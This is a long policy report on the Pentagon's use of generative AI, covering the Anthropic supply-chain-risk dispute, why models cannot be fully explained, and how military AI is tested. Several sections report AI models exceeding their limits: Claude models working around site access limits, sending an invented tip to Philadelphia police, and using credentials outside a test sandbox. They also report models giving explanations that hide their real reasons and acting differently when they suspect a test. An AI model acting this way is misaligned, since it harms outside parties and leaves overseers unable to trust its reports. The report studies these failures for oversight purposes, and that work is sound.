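The pillar also requires that no supplier be able to block, disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. These clauses closely fit Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was three months old by then.

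### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's best evidence that the policy is working is the number of people who use GenAI.mil, its internal chatbot site. About 3 million military and civilian staff can use it. Five months after the launch, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the site, entering "tens of millions of prompts" and setting up hundreds of thousands of agents.

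That is fast adoption, but average use is light. If "tens of millions" of prompts means 20 to 99 million, the average user sent about 15 to 75 over five months, or at most three or four a week. The 1.3 million users must include many who tried the site only once or twice, and a smaller group probably sent most of the prompts.

Much less is known about quality. The Pentagon said that the site was "cutting many tasks from months to days", but gave no example or accuracy figure. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the department had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success. Warren (2026) asked what testing it did to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, and how it checked AI-generated targeting information. For office work, even a modest audit would help, such as comparing 500 of the site's summaries with the originals and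 counting the serious omissions.

### How Anthropic lost its place

Much of the public record about what the Pentagon wants from its suppliers comes from its dispute with Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes at length from both sides' emails and memos.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) followed in July 2025 and was to last two years. The terms allowed work such as offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal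 autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Relations got worse in January 2026, after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

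On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would mark Claude as a danger to national security. The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

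Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits?

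The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael added a practical worry, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But even one such call would be a serious problem for a commander under attack. If each supplier had its own list of prohibited uses, an officer whose software combined models from three suppliers would have to keep track of three lists.

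Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a similar argument about dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier makes military operations less certain if it keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Warren's letter gives an example, the Pentagon's regular purchases of commercial data that include Americans' personal information. When analysts had to go through such data by hand, their limited time gave people some protection. A model could build a profile of everyone in a city, so the same lawful purchase now allows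 much more intrusive surveillance.

That is a good argument for a new law, but a weaker one for leaving the matter to a company, because Anthropic's contract could protect Americans only from surveillance with Claude, and only while the Pentagon remained a customer. Still, Congress had not passed such a law, and allowing "any lawful use" would remove the contractual limit without replacing it.

The limit on weapons is different because it mainly concerns whether the product works. A crane maker who sets a ten-tonne limit isn't claiming a say in what the builders build. Amodei said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had told the Pentagon in an earlier email that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise.

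Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" and replied that other suppliers had never raised them. But the lack of objections from other suppliers doesn't show that the models are reliable. The Pentagon could reasonably have said that makers are often too cautious, or that it would test any weapon itself. Comparing how often the weapon and a trained crew attack the wrong target under wartime conditions would provide better evidence than either side's assurances.

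Michael's memo on Anthropic also described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". The two sides seem to have disagreed less about the weaknesses of current models than about who should decide what to do about them.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, while Amazon and Oracle supply much of the computing. Warren said Reflection had not yet released a model to the public and asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to choose it.

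The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, which is a sound reason to use several. If one company withdraws or its model fails, staff can switch to another, and they can check one model's answers against another's. But testers have to evaluate every model. If just four of the companies each release a major new model every three months, testers will receive 16 a year and have 30 days for each.

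Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms, and asked for the full contracts. OpenAI reached its agreement in February, just as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and has published part of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the Pentagon may use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to established safety and oversight protocols. It also lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

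The first two are close to the limits that Anthropic refused to give up. But Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that the weapons limit applies only where law or policy requires human control, and Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI's technical arrangements may matter more. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, not on drones or other devices, and runs its own safety checks on their use. The Intercept (2026) reports that, after criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services.

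### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In March, a court in California suspended one of them, but in April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other during an active war.

In the California court's final ruling on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would. She noted that the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

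By then the Pentagon had abandoned its most alarming claim. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that this was impossible. An installed model is a fixed set of weights on a network the company can't reach, and changing it means replacing it with a newly trained model. The Pentagon offered no evidence against this. A week after his declaration, Michael discussed only the danger that Anthropic might tamper with the next version.

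On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but ruled that motives were irrelevant. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using systems that are "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

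The majority's argument about updates is the strongest part of the government's case. Nobody can read a model's future behaviour from its weights, so each new version requires some trust in the people who trained it. The Pentagon's own policy of seeking each new version within 30 days increases this dependence because it leaves less time for testing.

Government lawyers stressed how hard the models are to understand, calling them "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing in July, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any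 other such model. Any argument for excluding Claude because it is opaque is therefore also an argument for being careful with the models that replaced it.

The government answered that it trusted Anthropic less than other suppliers. Its lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Trust may be a good reason to choose one supplier over another, but it can't protect the Pentagon from faults the supplier hasn't found.

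On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

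At the start of December, Anthropic had won under one law and lost under the other, and the loss was enough to keep it out of Pentagon work. The California ruling still blocks Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company. Under the 2018 law, contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

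On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The California ruling mentions only two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, so Michael may have been referring to others that it dropped during the talks.

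### What a supplier knows about its model

A supplier knows what text it trained a model on, which answers it rewarded and which requests it taught the model to refuse. It also knows its own test results and how earlier versions failed. A customer can discover some of this only by using the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency had the commercial version, with Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit later treated those refusals as evidence of risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

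The Pentagon knows things about its use of Claude that Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov gave them. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before use, while Anthropic only answered questions and responded to requests. If Claude regularly confused two types of radar in intelligence reports, analysts might notice the errors without knowing the cause. Anthropic's staff, who would be best able to find the cause, would not hear of the problem unless the Pentagon told them.

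OpenAI may learn more about how the Pentagon uses its models, because it runs the safety checks itself and says they will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says it can update the checking software. Unless officials approve each update, this is hard to reconcile with the June memorandum's rule that no company may be able to block or materially change a system without the government's approval.

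The contract terms made public so far do not require suppliers to tell the Pentagon about known failures or hand over test results, though the full contracts may. Hegseth's January memo required documentation of AI systems' interfaces so that other companies can connect their products, but such documentation does not cover how a model fails. The June memorandum requires agencies to test their systems and prevent suppliers from interfering with them, but does not require agencies to ask suppliers what they already know about the systems.

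The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies a reason not to volunteer the information. According to the D.C. Circuit's majority, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. On that reading, a supplier could still accept "any lawful use" and warn that its model is bad at a particular task. But in the memo justifying the designation, Michael also held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude. Other suppliers may decide not to ask such questions, even when the answers would help the Pentagon avoid a mistake.

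## Why the makers cannot fully explain their models

A supplier that told the Pentagon everything it knew about its model still could not fully explain why the model gave a particular answer. Its engineers can look up every weight and repeat every step of the calculation, but they don't have a shorter description of those steps that would let them predict what the model will do with an input they haven't tried.

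### From weights to an answer

The classifier that sorts photographs into tanks, trucks and cars is small enough to show the problem. The training program set its 409,900 weights without recording what any of them is for. To score a photograph as a tank, the finished network calculates

tank score = Σⱼ vⱼ × max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the brightness of dot i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that unit j gives to that dot, and vⱼ is the weight on unit j's result. With 4,096 dots and 100 units, this one score depends on 409,700 weights.

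Studying the weights one at a time doesn't help much, because what a weight does depends on the photograph and on thousands of other weights. The network replaces negative totals with zero. If a unit's total for one photograph is −0.2, the unit contributes nothing, and a small change to one of its weights makes no difference. In a brighter photograph the total might be 0.1, and changing the same weight would then affect the score.

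A frontier language model has dozens of layers of units, and each layer's results feed the next. If a model uses 100 billion weights to produce each piece of text, someone checking one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to check the calculation for a single piece. This would confirm the arithmetic without explaining why the model wrote "likely" instead of "unlikely".

Engineers who understand one network still can't be sure what the next one will do. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study by a group of scientists who advise the US government, notes that networks for the same job end up with different weights if their training differs, even if only in the order of the data. These networks will probably produce different outputs in unusual cases, which are common in war.

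### Invented answers

Language models invent facts because they learn to produce likely text, and later training can make this worse. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points, and that the model has a probability p of being right. Answering beats staying silent only if

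p − (1 − p)k > 0, which simplifies to p > k/(1 + k)

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining to answer scores zero. Any guess is worth making when k is 0, but when k is 3 the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. An intelligence agency would want a high k, but a company competing for the top of a public ranking has a reason to train its model for a k of zero. A user can't simply look inside the model to see whether an answer is a guess or rests on something the model learned.

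In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry warned the Pentagon in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* about how often AI models invent answers. They cited the HalluLens benchmark, on which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of questions about things that don't exist.

Those figures are a poor guide to the models the Pentagon uses now. The benchmark dates from April 2025, it included small models as well as leading ones, and the models had to answer from memory. A current model that can search for documents should invent much less. The wide range of results is more useful to a buyer because it suggests that no single rate will apply to every model and task, so the Pentagon would have to measure the rate for its own models and tasks.

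### Small changes in the input

A small change to an image can make a network misidentify it. In the best-known example, which JASON showed the Pentagon, a network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, the network labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though people still see a panda.

The researchers had chosen the pattern using the network's own weights. To see why this works, suppose that a very simple network decides between "tank" and "truck" by adding up weighted brightness values, where each dot ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white. The weights are about 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker darkens every dot that counts towards "tank" by 0.01 and brightens every dot that counts against it by the same amount. Hardly anyone would notice, but all 4,096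 changes push the score in the same direction:

4,096 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 2.05

With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, this divides the odds of "tank" by nearly 8, so an 80% probability falls to about 34%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only 0.03, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. A network can therefore pass thousands of tests on pictures with random noise and still fail when an enemy chooses the noise.

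An enemy usually wouldn't have the weights, but patterns that fool one network often fool another with similar training. Hiding a real launcher this way is harder than altering an image file, because the angle and the light keep changing. Unlike these patterns, snow and dust aren't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, but they also reduce its accuracy.

### Stated reasons

People often ask a language model to explain its answer. The model generates the explanation as text, the same way it generated the answer, and the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

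In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of units produced a rough total while another produced the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Another Anthropic experiment that year tested how often models leave out a real reason for their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and the rates may differ for current ones, but more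 recent work gives a reason to expect gaps in their explanations too. Anthropic's researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing", according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

A model's stated reasons are still worth reading. If it writes that a missile test is likely because three sources agree, an analyst can check whether there are three sources. That check tests the argument but doesn't show whether the argument influenced the model's answer, so an analyst who finds it convincing shouldn't assume that the model will weigh sources the same way in the next report.

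### Behaviour that tests did not reveal

Training can also produce habits that nobody asked for or thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, such as submitting forms and working around limits on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of them as persistence, meaning that the model found a way around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

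On 18 July, a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

Anthropic's engineers learned about these actions by searching records of what the models had done, and such searches can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents, but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Because Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, only the government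 could search the records of classified work.

Testers are trying to catch such habits earlier. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls these tests "still nascent", partly because they must show whether a model will misbehave, which is harder than showing whether it can.

### What the Pentagon knew in 2017

The Pentagon had good advice about most of this before it started Project Maven in April 2017. Its research and engineering office had sponsored the JASON study, which came out that January. JASON expected AI to become part of most future military systems, but it found neural networks weak on qualities such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. It called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems. When the Pentagon asked whether anyone could verify that AI agents would do what people wanted, JASON replied that the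 methods were immature.

JASON suspected that the problem was inherent. It said that nobody could really understand how such a mass of numbers worked, so the network's response to all possible inputs was "unknowable". That claim is a little too strong for small networks. Later in 2017, Stanford researchers proved that networks of 300 units, designed to help drones avoid collisions, would give acceptable advice across whole ranges of inputs. Nobody can do the same for a frontier model, and it would be hard even to define a correct assessment of a foreign leader in a form that a computer could check.

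JASON advised putting networks inside larger systems whose other parts supervise them, setting requirements for error rates, and testing well outside the conditions that designers expect. The study was less accurate about what AI would be able to do. It saw no sign of rapid progress towards general-purpose AI and recommended only modest spending on it.

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, was already planning a programme on explainable AI. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, briefed possible contractors that August. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, give its aim as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It ran from 2017 to 2021 and looked at two uses, which AFCEA, a military communications association, described as supporting an analyst and recording the actions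 of autonomous unmanned systems. In Gunning's slides, the user of a future system understands why it gave an answer and not another, and knows when it will fail. The research teams tried three main methods:

- Deep explanation changes how a network learns so that it also produces features people recognise. A system in the slides labels a picture as a cat and points to its fur, whiskers and claws.
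- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow from the start, such as a short set of rules.
- Model induction treats the network as a black box and infers a simpler model from its inputs and outputs.

An engineer could use the last method on the vehicle classifier by covering parts of a photograph and seeing how the tank score changes. If covering the sand lowers the score more than covering the turret does, the network has learned the wrong thing. But these methods also need checking. In 2018, Google researchers found that some popular techniques for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave almost the same result even after the network's weights were scrambled.

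DARPA's teams also tested explanations on people. Typically, some participants saw only the system's answers and others also saw explanations. The teams compared how well the two groups did the task and predicted the system's behaviour, and whether they trusted it when it deserved trust. People liked getting explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. The effort of reading an explanation could make results worse. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong, but the retrospective concluded that no method suited every kind of user. The programme ended a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the teams had worked mostly on much smaller and narrower systems than analysts now use.

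### Reading single neurons

Interpretability has since progressed a lot, particularly in the last few months of 2026. Much of the new work is about neurons, the usual name for units like the 100 in the vehicle classifier.

Many neurons in a network seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers largely gave up on understanding networks one neuron at a time. Instead, they trained a second network to split the first one's activity into cleaner "features". In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in a version of Claude, for subjects including the Golden Gate Bridge and immunology. But Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that these were only a fraction of the total, and that finding them all might take more computing power than it took to train the model.

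In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are much easier to read than people thought. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately in the open model Qwen3-32B and estimated that about 90% of these responses had one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, one neuron that responds to both cats and cars does so because both have a pointed V shape. A neuron in a language model might respond first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

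*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that the 90% doesn't measure the same thing as the 1.7% from Cammarata's own work in 2023, although news reports compared the two. The 1.7% came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The 70% is partly due to a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

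Other results support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace a computation through about as few neurons as learned features, so they may not need the second network. In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. They also found that changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons.

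In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given only a description, a second AI model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron respond or was random text. That accuracy is high, but it wouldn't be enough to monitor a model in use. As with the launcher detector, false alarms would outnumber correct ones, by about 50 to 1 if the neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000 and about 5% of the rest are wrongly flagged. Descriptions were also less precise for weak responses. These matter less to the model, but removing the weakest 92% of responses still raised its prediction loss by 2.9%.

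Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He worries mainly that nobody can guarantee a complete account, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects may look harmless by itself but do something different in combination with others.

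Suppose an official who has to approve a new model wants to know that it will never turn "possible launcher" into "launcher" on a list of targets. Researchers could find neurons that respond to expressions of doubt and check that those neurons are active when the model reads sample reports. But to rule out the failure, they would need to know how those neurons interact with all the others on every report the model might receive. Most of the new results also come from open models such as Qwen and Llama. To repeat the work on a closed model, the official would need access to its weights or the supplier's help.

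The new methods are better at finding problems than at proving that there are none. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models, but were usually worse than purpose-built classifiers at detecting harmful text. The study also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A buyer who relied on the model's lower test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

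### People are opaque too

Supporters of fast adoption can reply that nobody can read an analyst's neurons either, and that people are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. The shoppers said they had chosen it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Armies also don't know exactly how dogs recognise the smell of explosives, but they trust the dogs because handlers test them on hidden samples. On this view, an official should ask how often a system is wrong compared with the person or method it would replace, and leave the study of its weights to researchers.

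Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before they understood the physics. Boilers often exploded, and inspections and pressure tests did much to make them safer. But those protections worked only when people took the time to act on the results. In 1865 the crew of the steamboat Sultana had a leaking boiler hastily patched to avoid a longer repair, and days later an explosion killed more than 1,100 people.

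The reply is right about tasks where mistakes are easy to count and conditions change little, such as translating routine messages or predicting demand for spare parts. An explanation may add little there, and DARPA's experiments suggest it can hinder the work. It would be hard to justify refusing a translation tool only because nobody can explain it if it makes half as many mistakes as people do.

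The case for relying on a model without fully understanding it is weaker when its mistakes are unfamiliar. A tired analyst may mistake a truck for a tank at dusk, and colleagues will expect that because they have made the same mistake. Nobody would expect an analyst to mistake a panda for a gibbon because of faint noise added to the picture, as an image model has done. Analysts also differ from one another, so a second analyst may catch the first one's error, while two copies of a model will tend to share it.

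Testing for rare but serious failures also takes a great many trials. If a system fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need this chance to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3/r trials without a failure. For a rate of one wrong strike in 2,000 uses, that means 6,000 flawless trials, or 200 a day if the Pentagon wants to field the model within 30 days. The trials would have to resemble wartime conditions, and testers would need to repeat at least some of them for the next version.

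More trials won't help if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the permitted area in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic reduced the behaviour without fully explaining it. But the new model also expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or learn to recognise the suspicion inside the network and switch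 it off.

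## How military AI is tested and overseen

Since the makers can't fully explain their models, the Pentagon has to rely mostly on testing to find out when a model will fail. It has tested weapons for decades, a process it calls test and evaluation.

### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

Testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a weapon against its written requirements, such as hitting a target of a certain size from ten miles away. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange, often against other soldiers who play the enemy. Congress didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy, so in 1983 it created the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee operational testing. By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until it has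 been through operational testing.

The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that used radar to find and track aircraft, did so badly in operational tests that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985. The army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

Testing a weapon once before deployment works for a gun because a gun does one job and troops get the same design that was tested. A language model does many jobs, and the supplier may replace it within months. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever" and say generative AI has made it obsolete.

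Testing a language model properly takes a lot of work, but it is feasible. Suppose a command uses a model for 20 tasks, from translating intercepted messages to drafting target lists, and tests each task under five sets of conditions. To be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 1% of uses, testers need about 300 trials without a failure for each combination, or 30,000 in all. At five minutes per answer, grading would take 2,500 hours, or a month's work for about 15 people. Testing 16 new models a year would take about 22 full-time staff, whom the Pentagon could easily find. Writing realistic trials and finding graders who know the right answers would be harder, and targeting would need a much lower failure rate than 1%.

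Testers also have to compare each version with the last. Say the old model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 960. The new model may have fixed 30 mistakes and introduced 20. An analyst who has learned the old model's weaknesses won't expect the 20 new mistakes, so a useful test report would list them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has recommended more continuous testing for weapons in general, with testers involved from the start, test plans that change along with the product, and regular feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. A separate GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that the Pentagon was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases because its policies didn't require it. As a result, one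 office could learn which testing terms to put in a contract without other offices finding out.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even a correct test result can mislead people. Suppose satellite pictures show 10,000 objects, 100 of them missile launchers. A detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It misses ten launchers and produces 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so fewer than half of its alerts are right.

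The same detector classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

An officer needs to know the share of alerts that are right, which is

share right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of objects that really are launchers. The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

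| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Tests tend to resemble the top rows of the table, where launchers are common, because testers need plenty of them to measure the detection rate. Launchers are usually rarer in war, and they become rarer still as an air campaign destroys them. Officers who learned to trust the alerts in the first week could therefore be badly wrong to trust them in the fifth.

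A detector whose alerts are right 48% of the time can still be very useful, because an analyst has to check only 189 objects instead of 10,000 and will find most of the launchers among them. The danger is that someone will treat an alert as a confirmed launcher before an analyst has checked it.

### When the conditions change

The table's figures apply only if the detection and false alarm rates are the same in war as they were in the test. These rates often change because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its makers trained or tested it on.

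In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program had worked well on pictures of a single missile that one sensor took at a slant. The Air Force then gave it pictures from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied about 90% accuracy. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

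The false confidence is more worrying than the drop in accuracy. If the program had reported 25% confidence, its users would have known to check its answers. But a confidence score comes from the same network as the answer, so unfamiliar pictures can make both unreliable. Only someone who knew what was in the pictures could have noticed the problem, and the Air Force noticed it in an experiment.

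Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. If the detection rate in the launcher example fell from 90% to 30% and the false alarm rate didn't change, the detector would miss 70 of the 100 launchers, and only 30 of its 129 alerts would be right.

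The soldiers were more accurate than Maven in those figures, but soldiers can't search thousands of pictures an hour. The figures are also nearly three years old, and the software has probably improved since then. They don't include a false alarm rate, so they don't show how many of Maven's alerts were right. No newer accuracy figures for Maven seem to be public, although US forces have since relied on it in the Iran campaign.

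Testers can reduce the problem by including bad weather, unfamiliar sensors and camouflage in their tests. They can't anticipate every condition, so someone also has to keep checking a sample of the system's output after troops start using it.

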